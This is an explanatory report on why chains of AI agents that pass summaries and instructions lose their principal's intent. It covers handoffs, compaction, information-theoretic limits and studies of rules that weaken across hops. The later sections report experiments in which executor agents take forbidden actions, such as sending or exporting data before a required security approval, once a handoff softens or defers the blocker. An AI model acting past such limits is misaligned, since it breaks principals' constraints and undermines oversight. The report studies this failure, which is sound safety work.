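# Alignment in multi-agent pipelines: why a chain of AI agents that pass on summaries and instructions is hard to predict

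## What is a multi-agent pipeline, and what passes between its agents?

In a multi-agent pipeline, several AI agents share one task, each working from what another agent has written. One agent might read a contract and write notes on it, a second turn the notes into a plan, and a third carry out the plan without ever opening the contract. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, note that companies already use multi-agent systems in research tools, software engineering, data analytics and customer service. The person who requests the work usually speaks only to the first agent. The agent that sends the email or changes the database may be several messages away, and whether the person's wishes reach it depends on what the agents in between wrote down.

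### Agents, and why builders use more than one

Each agent is built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more of it. A developer turns the model into an agent by giving it a role, a task and some tools (web search, a file system, an email account) and running it in repeated steps. The model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model writes its next request. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent by its model, its role, its tools, the other agents it can reach and any task it starts with. Two agents can therefore run on the same model and do quite different jobs.

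An agent can only take into account what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take in at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Context engineering*, a tutorial from Claude's developer Anthropic (He, 2026), an agent compares organisms used in ageing research by reading eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each. Earlier Claude models, which had windows of 200,000 tokens, stop partway through the job. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has a window of a million tokens, finishes it, but by then about 96 per cent of the text in the window is file contents, most of which the model has already taken notes on. A larger window mostly postpones the problem, because a model's recall gets less accurate as its window fills, an effect that developers call context rot.

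One reason to split a task is that each agent gets its own context window. Shen and colleagues add that agents can work in parallel and that each can specialise. Cost is another reason. In interviews for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), some teams said that they send simple subtasks to small, cheap models and keep the powerful ones for harder reasoning. The same study surveyed people who build agents for real use, and 59 per cent of the deployed systems for which it had an answer combined more than one model. That was only 22 systems, and some of them paired a language model with, say, a speech model, which does not make a pipeline.

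### A line, or a coordinator with subagents

The simplest pipeline is a line, in which each agent finishes its part and passes the result to the next. One system that Pan and colleagues studied helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent can make some choices within a step but can't change the order. If a separate agent handled each step, the system would be a line. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 16 had fixed the sequence in advance, giving up some capability for more control. Some of the sequences had more than 20 subtasks.

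A line of agents suits work whose steps the builder knows beforehand. When the steps depend on what the agents find as they work, builders tend to put one agent, the coordinator, in charge. The coordinator divides the task, assigns the parts to subagents and collects what they send back. In *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 recorded conference talks by practitioners and found that both designs were in regular use and that practitioners commonly started by dividing a task into specialised roles.

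The best-documented coordinator system is Claude's Research feature, which Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described in June 2025. A lead agent receives the user's question, plans an approach, and saves the plan to external memory, because the software cuts off the conversation if it passes 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. The lead agent then creates subagents, typically three to five at once, and writes a brief for each. The subagents search the web separately and report back. The lead agent reads their reports, decides whether to run another round, and writes up the findings. Finally, a citation agent matches the claims in the write-up to the source documents. This last step adds a short line to the coordinator, and many real systems combine the two shapes in this way.

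On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone. (Both models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.) One question asked for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched one by one and failed. Much of the gain seems to come from reading more. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in scores. Using more tokens also costs more money. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many.

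Many companies were trying AI agents in 2026, but far fewer were running teams of them. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey, report that 40 per cent of respondents from large organisations were scaling up AI agents of any kind, against 27 per cent a year earlier. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), a survey of more than 500 technical leaders, found that 57 per cent of organisations used agents for work with several stages, but one agent can do such work alone, and Anthropic sells the product. In Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026*, three-quarters of business leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have them doing serious work, and multi-agent systems at scale are "rarer still". Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also calls true multi-agent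 systems a technology in its infancy, but adds that agents already work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, sending it a well-defined request and getting back a well-defined result. Pipelines mostly work this way, so they depend heavily on the request and the result.

### What a handoff contains and what it leaves behind

A handoff is the message or document that one agent passes to another as the basis for its work, and each such transfer is called a hop. A full handoff would include the goal, what the sender has found so far, and evidence that lets the receiver check those findings. It would also include constraints on how the receiver may do the task, such as "do not send without approval", and permissions, such as being allowed to use the customer database or spend up to a certain sum.

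Few handoffs contain all of this. In early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead agent gave its subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then taught the lead agent to write fuller briefs, with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task. That is a good list for web research, where a misunderstanding mostly wastes effort, but it has no separate item for a user's prohibitions, which would have to be included under the boundaries.

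The receiving agent usually has no way to learn what a handoff omits. In the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues built, each agent runs in a separate conversation and cannot see the other agents' reasoning or chat history. The agents share information only through messages or files that they can open. The basic team has one project manager and eight coders. The manager reads the task description, splits the work into eight parts and gives one to each coder. The coders cannot message one another.

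The receiving agent normally cannot see the sender's full history, including the options the sender considered and dropped. If the sender rejects a source as unreliable and passes on only the good ones, the receiver cannot tell the rejected source from one that nobody looked at, and may fetch it. The receiver also gets a paraphrase of the user's words instead of the originals, and cannot judge how close the paraphrase is.

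People in an office would sort out much of this by asking. That wasn't possible in the 2025 version of Anthropic's system, where the lead agent waited for a whole batch of subagents to finish and could not steer them while they worked. Builders can instead let the receiving agent look at the original work. Anthropic recommends that subagents save long outputs to files and pass on only a reference, which reduces the loss of information it calls the "game of telephone". Later experiments have measured this loss.

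### Compaction: a handoff to oneself

A single agent on a long job makes handoffs too. When its history grows too long for the context window, the software can turn the conversation so far into a transcript, ask the model to summarise it, and replace the old messages with the summary. Developers call this compaction. The agent that continues is the same model in the same role, but like any other agent receiving a handoff, it has the summary and not the history.

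He ran the ageing-research task on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with compaction set to begin at 180,000 tokens. The second batch of documents pushed the conversation past that limit, so the model wrote a summary of about 2,800 tokens and the agent continued with fewer than 6,000 tokens in its context window. He then searched the summary for short strings matching six details. It included the three central ones, such as the 18-day median lifespan of the worm *C. elegans*, but not the three obscure ones, which all came from appendix tables. He had picked those three expecting them to be lost, and he checked only one summary, so the result illustrates the effect but doesn't show how often it happens.

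The summary covers the user's messages as well as the documents. In He's example, the task was in the user's first message, and after compaction the agent was working from its own restatement of it. If the window fills up again, the next summary also summarizes the previous one, so even a single agent can produce a chain of handoffs. The standard summary prompt calls for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings". It does not mention limits on what the agent may do, though a developer can write a prompt that does. Developers can also keep the most recent turns word for word, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Compaction overview*. The user's original request is usually the oldest turn, so this option does little to preserve it. A developer can preserve the request by repeating it in the standing instructions that go to the model at every step.

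### When a pipeline counts as aligned

A pipeline's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. In this report, a pipeline is aligned if, as a whole, it does what its principal asked, within the limits that the principal and the model's developer have set.

Researchers need a standard that is easier to score in experiments. Shen and colleagues take the rules that a developer has published for its models (for Claude, a document that Anthropic calls a constitution) as a minimum standard, and count departures from them as misalignment. Srinivasan and colleagues compare the team with a single agent that runs on the same model and does the whole task, which they take to show what a fully informed and aligned decision-maker would do. The two standards can give different results, since an agent working alone may also break the developer's rules. Both also miss some ordinary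 failures. A pipeline that sends out a harmless document a day before its principal wanted may break none of the developer's rules, but it has not done what the principal asked, which is why the definition includes the principal's own limits. The definition also assumes that the request has a settled meaning for the agents to follow, which is open to objection.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a user at a company wants an outside vendor to receive a summary of a network upgrade plan by Friday, but only after the company's security team has approved the summary. This condition is a blocker, a constraint that forbids an action until something else has happened. Four agents handle the job in sequence. The reviewer reads the plan, the planner decides what the summary should cover, the writer drafts it, and the sender has the email account. Each agent sees only the message addressed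 to it and any attachments.

| Written by | Read by | Message |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The reviewer | "Please get a summary of the attached network plan to the vendor by Friday. Nothing goes out until security has approved the summary." |
| The reviewer | The planner | "I have read the network plan (attached). Sections 2 and 4 cover what the vendor needs. Section 3 lists internal server addresses. The user would like a summary with the vendor by Friday, after security approval." |
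| The planner | The writer | "Write a one-page summary for the vendor from sections 2 and 4 (attached). Due Friday. The process includes a security review." |
| The writer | The sender | "The vendor summary is finished and attached. Due Friday. Process as planned, including security review." |

The sender opens its message on Thursday afternoon. It has the summary, the vendor's address and a working email tool. The security team has not seen the summary.

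## How much information survives a chain of summaries?

After three agents rewrote the request, the sender in the network example was told that there is a "security review", but not that the user forbade sending anything before security approved. The obvious guess is that each rewrite loses a little information and the losses accumulate, which a simple formula can express.

### A fixed loss at every hop

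Suppose that every hop loses the same share, ε, of the intent that reaches it. After k hops, (1 − ε)^k of the original intent remains, so the chain has lost 1 − (1 − ε)^k. If ε is 0.03, the chain loses about 14 per cent after five hops and about 26 per cent after ten. A builder who checks each handoff separately could therefore find only small losses and miss how much the whole pipeline loses.

The economist Oliver Williamson applied this reasoning to companies in his 1967 paper *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. Only part of what a subordinate does serves the superior's aims, and these fractions multiply across layers of management, so each layer that a growing firm adds weakens the control of the people at the top. Williamson called this control loss and offered it as a reason why firms stop growing. Control loss is broader than information loss because it concerns what employees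 do as well as what they hear.

Applying the formula to a chain of AI agents requires some strong assumptions. The share has to be the same at every hop, although one agent may be summarizing a long plan while the next copies three sentences. Lost content can't be recovered, so no agent may reopen the original or ask about it. Messages can lose content but never gain false content. And any 3 per cent of the intent has to matter as much as any other. This last assumption is plainly wrong for constraints. In the network example, the blocker takes up nine of the 23 words in the user's message. A chain that drops those nine words gets the job badly wrong, whereas dropping "attached" does no harm. The other assumptions can be tested by experiment, and they mostly fail too.

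### What a message can contain

Information theory gives a firmer result that needs no fixed ε. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to agents. (In their title, "multi-hop" describes questions that take several facts to answer, and has nothing to do with hops between agents.)

Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context that the sending agent has, and M the message it writes. The mutual information I(Y; C) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The sender writes M from C alone, perhaps with some randomness. Someone who already has C therefore learns nothing more about Y by reading M, or in symbols, I(Y; M | C) = 0. Now add up what C and M together reveal about Y, once starting with C and once starting with M. The totals must agree:

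I(Y; C) + I(Y; M | C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M)

The second term on the left is zero and mutual information is never negative, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

This is the data processing inequality. The difference between the two sides, I(Y; C | M), is the information about the answer that is in the context but not in the message.

Tran and Kiela also prove that an agent making the best possible use of C is no more likely to make a mistake than one making the best possible use of the message M. The agent that holds C could always write M itself, put C aside, and answer from M just as the receiving agent would.

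Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, extend this to whole networks of agents. If all the agents work from the same evidence, no arrangement of them can beat an ideal decision-maker who has that evidence. For a line of agents they also work out how the losses combine. They score each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, and under that score the total loss is a plain sum with one term per hop:

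I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; M₍L−1₎ | M₍L₎)

Here M₀ is the original evidence and M₍L₎ is the last message. Each term is zero or positive. A longer chain is no worse if the extra hop preserves what matters, but a single bad hop can lose nearly everything. I think this sum is better than the simple formula because it captures how losses accumulate without assuming that each hop loses a fixed share.

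The inequality applies only while no new information comes in. It does not cover a subagent that searches the web or runs a test, because that adds information that was not in C. Ao and colleagues illustrate this with 200 invented entities that no model could know about. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini correctly answered 24.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions about them without a look-up tool, about the rate of guessing, and 82.7 per cent with one.

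The inequality also compares only ideal readers. Language models are far from ideal, so it doesn't predict what a particular model will do with a long context.

### Why a shorter message can still help

Suppose the model effectively works from C′, a version of C in which some details are hard to find. Both C′ and M derive from C, so neither can contain more information about the answer than C does. But the inequality doesn't determine which of the two contains more. A good short message can be more useful to a model than a long text it reads poorly.

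Tran and Kiela tested this by deliberately damaging the text. They gave Alibaba's model Qwen3-30B-A3B questions that need four linked facts, and compared one agent with a chain of agents with the same total allowance for reasoning. The single agent did better when they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, but the chain was clearly ahead at 70 per cent. Blanking out tokens gave a similar crossover. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences, the single agent kept at least a small lead at the heaviest level of each. Both systems worked from the damaged text, so the test imitates poor reading and does not measure how badly models read intact text.

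On undamaged questions, the single agent usually matched or beat the line. With 1,000 tokens for reasoning, it averaged 41.8 per cent against the line's 37.9 per cent, across two sets of questions and four models that are now old (Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Some of the line's errors seem to come from information lost between agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 questions right alone but wrong as a line, and in 23 of these the correct answer appeared in the line's reasoning but not in its final answer.

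Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, put the cost and the benefit of a short message into one expression. They borrow from the information bottleneck, a theory of how to compress data while keeping the part that predicts something of interest. In the notation used above, the gain from replacing the full context with a message is

gain = H(C | M) − β × [I(C; Y) − I(M; Y)],

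where Y is now what the next agent has to work out, given its own instructions. The first term is the amount of context that the message leaves out, which counts as a benefit because it can no longer distract the next agent. The bracket is the relevant information lost. The weight β stands for the ability of the receiving model. A strong model can pick out what it needs from a cluttered context, so it gains little from a tidy message and feels the omissions more.

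Yu and colleagues tested this by running the same sequence of subtasks both with separate agents that pass on compressed messages and with one agent that keeps everything in view. The numbers below are the change in score, in percentage points, from using separate agents.

| Task | What the next agent needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | The location and state of one object | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
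| WebShop (online shopping) | Product details and search history | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| TravelPlanner (hard constraints only) | Consistency across the whole trip | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | Exact identifiers, times and addresses | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

The results broadly fit the theory. Separate agents help where a short message can hold everything the next one needs, and the advantage shrinks or reverses for the strongest of the three models. But the fit is loose. Yu and colleagues didn't measure β, and instead judged from the structure of each task how hard it would be to write a sufficient message. On WorkBench, the middle model lost the most, though the theory suggests the strongest should have. Qwen3.5-27B is also far less capable than a frontier model, so the trend towards smaller gains covers only a small part of the range of model capability.

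A less prominent result in the theory matters more for pipelines, which is that a message can be sufficient for the next agent and useless to the one after. Yu and colleagues show that sufficiency carries over only if the next agent's own target already captures everything the later agent will need. The network example does not meet this condition. The planner needs to know which parts of the plan the vendor should see, and the writer needs those parts. Only the sender needs to know that nothing may go out before security approves. Every earlier agent therefore has to pass on a rule that makes no difference to its own work, and an agent that shortens its message to suit the next agent will tend to leave that rule out.

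### Copying twelve facts over six hops

People have compared such chains to the game of telephone since at least 2024, when Perez and colleagues had models retell texts repeatedly and described the states the texts settled into. In early 2025, Mohamed and colleagues found that chains of translations distort information. Both papers used models that are now old, and retelling and translation are rather different from handing over a task.

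*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) reports a test, run that summer, that was closer to a real handoff. A program generated short briefs about a software migration, an incident or a delivery problem. Each brief contained twelve facts, including a budget, a deadline, the owner of a task and something that nobody was allowed to do. The first agent read the brief and reissued it in full. Every later agent saw only the message before it and reissued that, for six hops in all. Because the program had made up the facts, Zeng could check the messages against them instead of relying on another model's opinion. The same grading model read each message and answered twelve questions, and a program marked the answers.

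Zeng repeated this with five formats: free prose; prose with an instruction to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly; JSON, a structured data format, with six fixed headings; lines that each give a subject, a relation and an object; and lists of labels and their values. The strong agents ran on DeepSeek-v4-flash and passed on 100 briefs in each format. The weak agents ran on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough for a home computer, and passed on 50.

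With the strong model, messages in every format still contained at least 97.3 per cent of the facts after six hops, and prose with the added instruction kept all of them. Most of the loss happened when the first agent put the brief into the format. The lists of labels, for instance, lost 2.7 per cent of the facts at the first hop and practically nothing in the next five.

With the weak model the formats kept between 61 and 82 per cent. Precise prose came out best and the three-part lines came out worst. JSON behaved oddly: it lost 20 per cent of the facts at the first hop and then less than 5 points over the remaining five, whereas free prose lost nearly 22 points over those same five hops. (Whether builders should therefore use structured formats is a matter of remedies, which come later.)

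Zeng also tested whether extra work makes agents pass on a brief less accurately. In one condition, each agent using the strong model first had to explain which item in the brief was most urgent. The messages grew by 24 to 53 per cent, but recall after six hops changed by less than two points in every format. Software removed the explanation before passing the message on, so the result does not cover agents that pass on their own thoughts in place of the brief.

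Zeng's last experiment tested how mistakes travel down the chain. At the third hop, Zeng replaced the name of a task's owner with a made-up one, then let one copy of the chain continue with the wrong name and another with the right one. Zeng ran this only on the weak model, and only in 164 of 200 chains, because the name had already disappeared from the rest. Depending on the format, the false name survived to the sixth hop in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, and the true name in 86 to 100 per cent. The swap did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. No agent could have spotted the error, since nothing else in the brief implied the right name. The experiment therefore shows that a chain passes on an error about as reliably as a true fact, but not whether agents would correct a mistake that the rest of the message contradicts.

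### Chains that transform what they receive

Zeng and others cite a much worse result from Ao and colleagues. In their experiment, accuracy fell from 90.7 per cent with one agent to 22.5 per cent with five in a chain. The figures come from the first version of the paper, dated 31 March 2026.

The agents answered 200 four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. A single agent on gpt-4.1-mini read each question and answered it. In the three-agent line, the first agent read the question and wrote two or three paragraphs explaining it and identifying the relevant fields of knowledge. The second agent saw only those paragraphs and reasoned about the options. The third saw only the second agent's text and picked a letter. The two-agent and five-agent lines worked the same way.

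| Agents in the line | Handoffs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 41.2% |
| 3 | 2 | 43.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 22.5% |

The loss came at the first handoff. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the single agent was about 66 points above chance and the pair only 16. The first handoff therefore removed three-quarters of the accuracy above chance, and adding a third agent lowered it no further. The first agent's prompt explains much of this. It included an instruction, in capitals, not to answer the question, but no instruction to repeat the question or the four options. The last agent may well have been choosing among letters without knowing what they stood for. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did no better in the three-agent line, falling from 89.9 to 37.0 per cent, which suggests that the missing content mattered more than the model's skill.

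In another version, the agents passed on estimated probabilities for options A to D instead of prose. On a subset of 50 questions, the three-agent line then got 75.2 per cent right, against 58.1 per cent with prose. At least part of this gain arises because an agent that writes down probabilities for the four options has in effect answered the question, though Ao and colleagues treat the gain as an effect of the message format.

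A second body of evidence comes from editing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a test built from real documents in 52 professional fields, from accounting to crystallography. Each editing task is paired with one that reverses it. For example, a model might split a charity's ledger into one file per spending category, then merge the files back into one ledger in date order. Each edit happens in a fresh session that has the current files and the instruction but no memory of earlier edits, so each one is in effect a handoff through a document. Each pair of edits should restore the original document, and a program written for that type of document scores how close the result is.

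Over 20 edits, the three best of 19 models lost about a quarter of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended at 80.9 out of 100, Claude 4.6 Opus at 73.1 and GPT 5.4 at 71.5. Stronger models have come out since, and scores on this test had been rising quickly. GPT-4o, which is about 16 months older than GPT 5.4, scored 14.7. Giving four of the models tools for running code and editing files made their scores slightly worse. Document length had a larger effect. GPT 5.4 ended at 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and at 59.9 on documents of about 10,000.

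These scores can be used to check the fixed-share formula, because if ε is constant, the first step of a chain is enough to predict its end. The table compares that prediction with the actual result for the editing test, where one step is a pair of edits, and for Zeng's relay.

| Chain | Left after step 1 | Predicted at the end | Observed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng: Qwen2.5-1.5B, precise prose, 6 hops | 96.2% | 79% | 81.7% |
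| Zeng: Qwen2.5-1.5B, JSON, 6 hops | 80.0% | 26% | 75% |
| Zeng: DeepSeek-v4-flash, labels and values, 6 hops | 97.3% | 85% | 97% |
| Laban and colleagues: GPT 5.4, 10 pairs of edits | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Laban and colleagues: Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10 pairs of edits | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |

The formula's prediction is close only for the weak model copying precise prose. In every other case, it underestimates how much information survives, because the early steps lose more than the later ones.

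The averages also don't show how unevenly the loss happens. Laban and colleagues looked at individual runs and found that most pairs of edits did almost no harm, while a few lost 10 to 30 points or more at once. Drops of at least 10 points made up roughly 80 per cent or more of the total loss, and 38 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had at least one such drop by the end. A user of these models would therefore see a chain that usually works but occasionally damages the document badly, rather than the small, steady losses that an ε of 3 per cent suggests.

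Weak models mostly deleted material, while stronger ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder for the next agent to notice than deletions.

### When the coordinator adds something

A handoff can also go wrong when something is added. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) studied the smallest possible case, in which a request goes to a subagent and an answer comes back. The tasks were simple lists of facts to look up, such as the release years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. Either one agent searched the web itself, or a coordinator without web access passed the items to subagents that had it. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, each time using the same model as coordinator and subagent.

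For facts older than the models' training data, accuracy averaged 77 per cent both with a single agent and with compulsory delegation. For newer facts, the single agent averaged 75 per cent, compulsory delegation 66, and coordinators that could choose whether to delegate 64. Results varied widely around these averages. GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth figures fell from 89 to 35 per cent, while Qwen3-30B did better with compulsory delegation in six of eight settings.

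The loss came from details the coordinators added, not from compression, because these requests contained hardly anything to summarise. Asked about *The Night We Met*, a novel published in 2026, GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of the Lord Huron song of that name, and the subagent correctly reported 2015. When GPT-5 had to delegate and told its subagent what kind of work a title was, it was right 93 per cent of the time for older books and 6 per cent for new ones. The added details were helpful background for older books, but for new ones they sent the subagent after the wrong thing, and it couldn't tell because it never saw the user's list.

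Information also went missing on the way back from subagent to coordinator. When a website refused access, a single agent saw the error and could try elsewhere, and it still got 73 per cent of the affected items right, compared with 54 per cent under compulsory delegation. A coordinator saw only the subagent's final answer, so unless the subagent mentioned the failed page, the coordinator might send another subagent to the same site. Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to report such failures, but this helped only a little.

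### Is copying safe and transforming risky?

To reconcile the near-perfect relay with the collapse that Ao and colleagues saw, Zeng proposes that a strong model loses almost nothing when it copies, and that chains collapse when agents have to transform what they receive or when the model is weak. This is a sensible first reading, but it compares experiments that differ in nearly everything else, including the model, the task and the measure. Zeng counted surviving facts, whereas Ao and colleagues counted correct answers, and a single missing detail can make an answer wrong.

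Some of the evidence doesn't fit the idea that more drastic transformations lose more information. Turning a question into four probabilities is a drastic transformation, yet it did far less damage than prose did. In the editing test, 17 of the 19 models could restructure Python code back and forth 20 times and keep at least 98 per cent of it, but the same kinds of operation badly damaged recipes and earnings statements. The coordinators in the delegation study also spoiled requests that they could have copied.

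I think a better explanation is that information survives a handoff when the sender can tell what later agents will need and reproduce it exactly. A copy includes everything they might need, while a transformation includes it only if the sender guesses correctly. The quiz prompt made a wrong guess almost certain. The models have had a lot of practice with Python, but none with a novel they had never heard of. This explanation fits all four studies, but I came up with it after seeing their results. None of them ran the experiment that would settle the question, which is to give the same model the same brief and have one chain copy it while another turns it into notes, a plan and a draft.

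Zeng acknowledges another weakness in the result. Every agent was told to reissue the complete handoff, so the relay measures what models can preserve when told to preserve everything. Few real handoffs come with that instruction. The lead agent in Anthropic's early research system wrote its subagents only a few words, and the standard prompt for compaction is to include whatever is helpful. The old telephone games have the opposite weakness, because models that dropped details they weren't asked to keep may still have been able to keep them.

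In Zeng's relay, some agents wrote free prose and others had an extra instruction to be exact. After six hops, the extra instruction raised the share of facts that survived word for word by less than a point for the strong model and by about 11 points for the weak one. But even the agents writing free prose were told to pass on the complete handoff, so this comparison understates the effect of giving no such instruction.

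A builder could add that instruction to every prompt in one sentence, and for a short brief passed between strong models that should be enough. For longer work, it defeats the purpose of splitting the work up, which is to let each agent read less. Yu and colleagues prove that agents with no limit on message length can reproduce exactly what a single agent would do by passing on everything, but they then have the single agent's crowded context window too. If each agent is to read less, somebody has to decide what to leave out.

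Recall is also a lenient test. A prohibition in one of Zeng's briefs counted as preserved if the grading model could find it in the last message when asked about it directly, and no agent in the relay had to obey it.

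## Why does a rule stop being obeyed when the next agent can still read it?

An agent can find a prohibition in its handoff, repeat it correctly when asked, and still go ahead, because an earlier agent has reworded it so that it no longer forbids anything. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on this problem. In its opening example, which closely resembles the network case, a vendor is due to get a redacted summary that includes non-public security controls. Company policy requires a security review before sharing, and a reviewing agent flags that the approval is missing. The agent that writes the handoff then calls the approval "a formality" to complete afterwards, which "should not block the deadline". The last agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary.

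Nobody granted approval along the way, and the last agent had that information. Sun and colleagues therefore separate semantic availability, meaning the information is still there, from operational preservation, meaning the constraint still restricts what the agent may do. A recall test like Zeng's measures only availability.

### What a blocker consists of

Sun and colleagues describe a blocker by four parts: its stop status (the action is forbidden for now), the unmet prerequisite, the authority who can resolve the blocker, and a fallback the agent may use in the meantime. The network example shows that an agent can pass on some of these parts and lose others.

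| Part | The user's message | The message that the sender received |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | "Nothing goes out" | Gone |
| Prerequisite | Security has approved the summary | A "security review", with no sign that it is still outstanding |
| Authority | Security | Implied at most |
| Fallback | Not stated | Not stated |

### Five ways to weaken a blocker

The experiment consists of 1,296 episodes on invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data, changing an audit log or sharing a restricted document. In each episode, a reviewer with the full record identifies the blocker, a second model call writes the handoff, and an executor chooses from a fixed list of actions. The executor sees the handoff and the goal but not the full policy. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every episode, so any failure arose in a later stage.

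In the matched control episodes, the handoff carried the blocker forward exactly as the record stated it. Every control handoff kept its blocker in force, and no executor took a forbidden action. In the other episodes, Sun and colleagues kept the task and permissions the same but changed how the handoff was written in one of five ways. The table gives the strongest version of each change.

| Kind of change | What happens to the blocker | Blockers deactivated | Forbidden actions |
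|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop compression | Repeated shortening removes parts of it | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Ownership deferral | The approval becomes the next agent's problem | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Convergence | Repeated assurances of low risk drown it out | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation | It becomes an adjustment to an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution | A similar past case stands in for current approval | 38.3% | 24.2% |

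A rule counts as "deactivated" when the handoff no longer makes the action depend on resolving the blocker and shows some sign of weakening, such as a caveat or a missing part. The measure therefore includes both rules that the next agent can still read and rules that are gone. Multihop compression damaged or removed the prerequisite in 73.6 per cent of handoffs, so much of its 97.2 per cent deactivation rate is ordinary information loss. The convergence runs are closer to the vendor example, because 63.9 per cent of handoffs lost the stop status but only 37.5 per cent lost the prerequisite. In at least a quarter of handoffs, therefore, the next agent could still read the prerequisite but was no longer told to stop.

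A program scored the handoffs, partly using judgments from the model that wrote them, which is a weakness. To check the scores, Sun and colleagues gave 240 handoffs to five other models without identifying the condition each came from. By majority vote, these models found deactivation in under 2 per cent of the handoffs meant to preserve the blocker and in about 90 per cent of the rest.

### Why the worst handoffs did not cause the most forbidden actions

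Ownership deferral deactivated fewer blockers than multihop compression but led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. The two measures can differ because deactivation describes the handoff document, while a forbidden action is an agent's response to it. An executor can be cautious about a bad handoff, especially if the handoff gives it no reason to proceed. Compression mostly removes material, but deferral can add an apparent reason to proceed. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, an old memory note is left looking like authorisation, while nobody in particular is given the duty to get approval. An executor that receives both an open question and an apparent answer may well act on the answer. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

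A smaller set of runs, with 48 episodes per procedure, shows the same gap. A light summary deactivated 25 per cent of blockers but led to no forbidden actions. An ordinary two-hop handoff deactivated every blocker, and the executor took the forbidden action 54.2 per cent of the time. With three hops and added text suggesting that everyone agreed on delivery, that rate rose to 83.3 per cent, even though two hops had already been enough to deactivate every blocker. The procedures also differed in format, so the added text may not fully explain the increase. A builder who checked only final actions would have approved the light summaries without noticing that they had deactivated a quarter of the blockers.

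It is less certain that deferral is more dangerous than compression. Sun and colleagues rebuilt the test in AutoGen and LangGraph, two toolkits for building multi-agent systems. Compression led to forbidden actions in 75 per cent of episodes in AutoGen and 87.5 per cent in LangGraph, while deferral did so in 75 per cent and 62.5 per cent. Each figure comes from only eight episodes, so these results don't establish that compression is more dangerous, but they are a reason not to assume that deferral is.

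### How firmly a rule has to be worded

In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent can soften a rule before the next agent stops following it. They gave an agent a handoff containing a private detail, for example that someone's meeting conflict is an appointment with an immigration lawyer, and changed only the wording of the restriction. The table shows how many of 48 outputs disclosed the detail.

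| Restriction in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| The detail "is confidential" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose" | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These counts come from matching exact phrases and known aliases. A detector that also caught paraphrases found more disclosures, but the same sharp drop after "use discretion". A polite request worked nearly as well as an order, so forcefulness seems to matter less than whether the wording tells the agent what to avoid. "Use discretion" mentions a concern but leaves the decision to the agent, much as "the process includes a security review" does.

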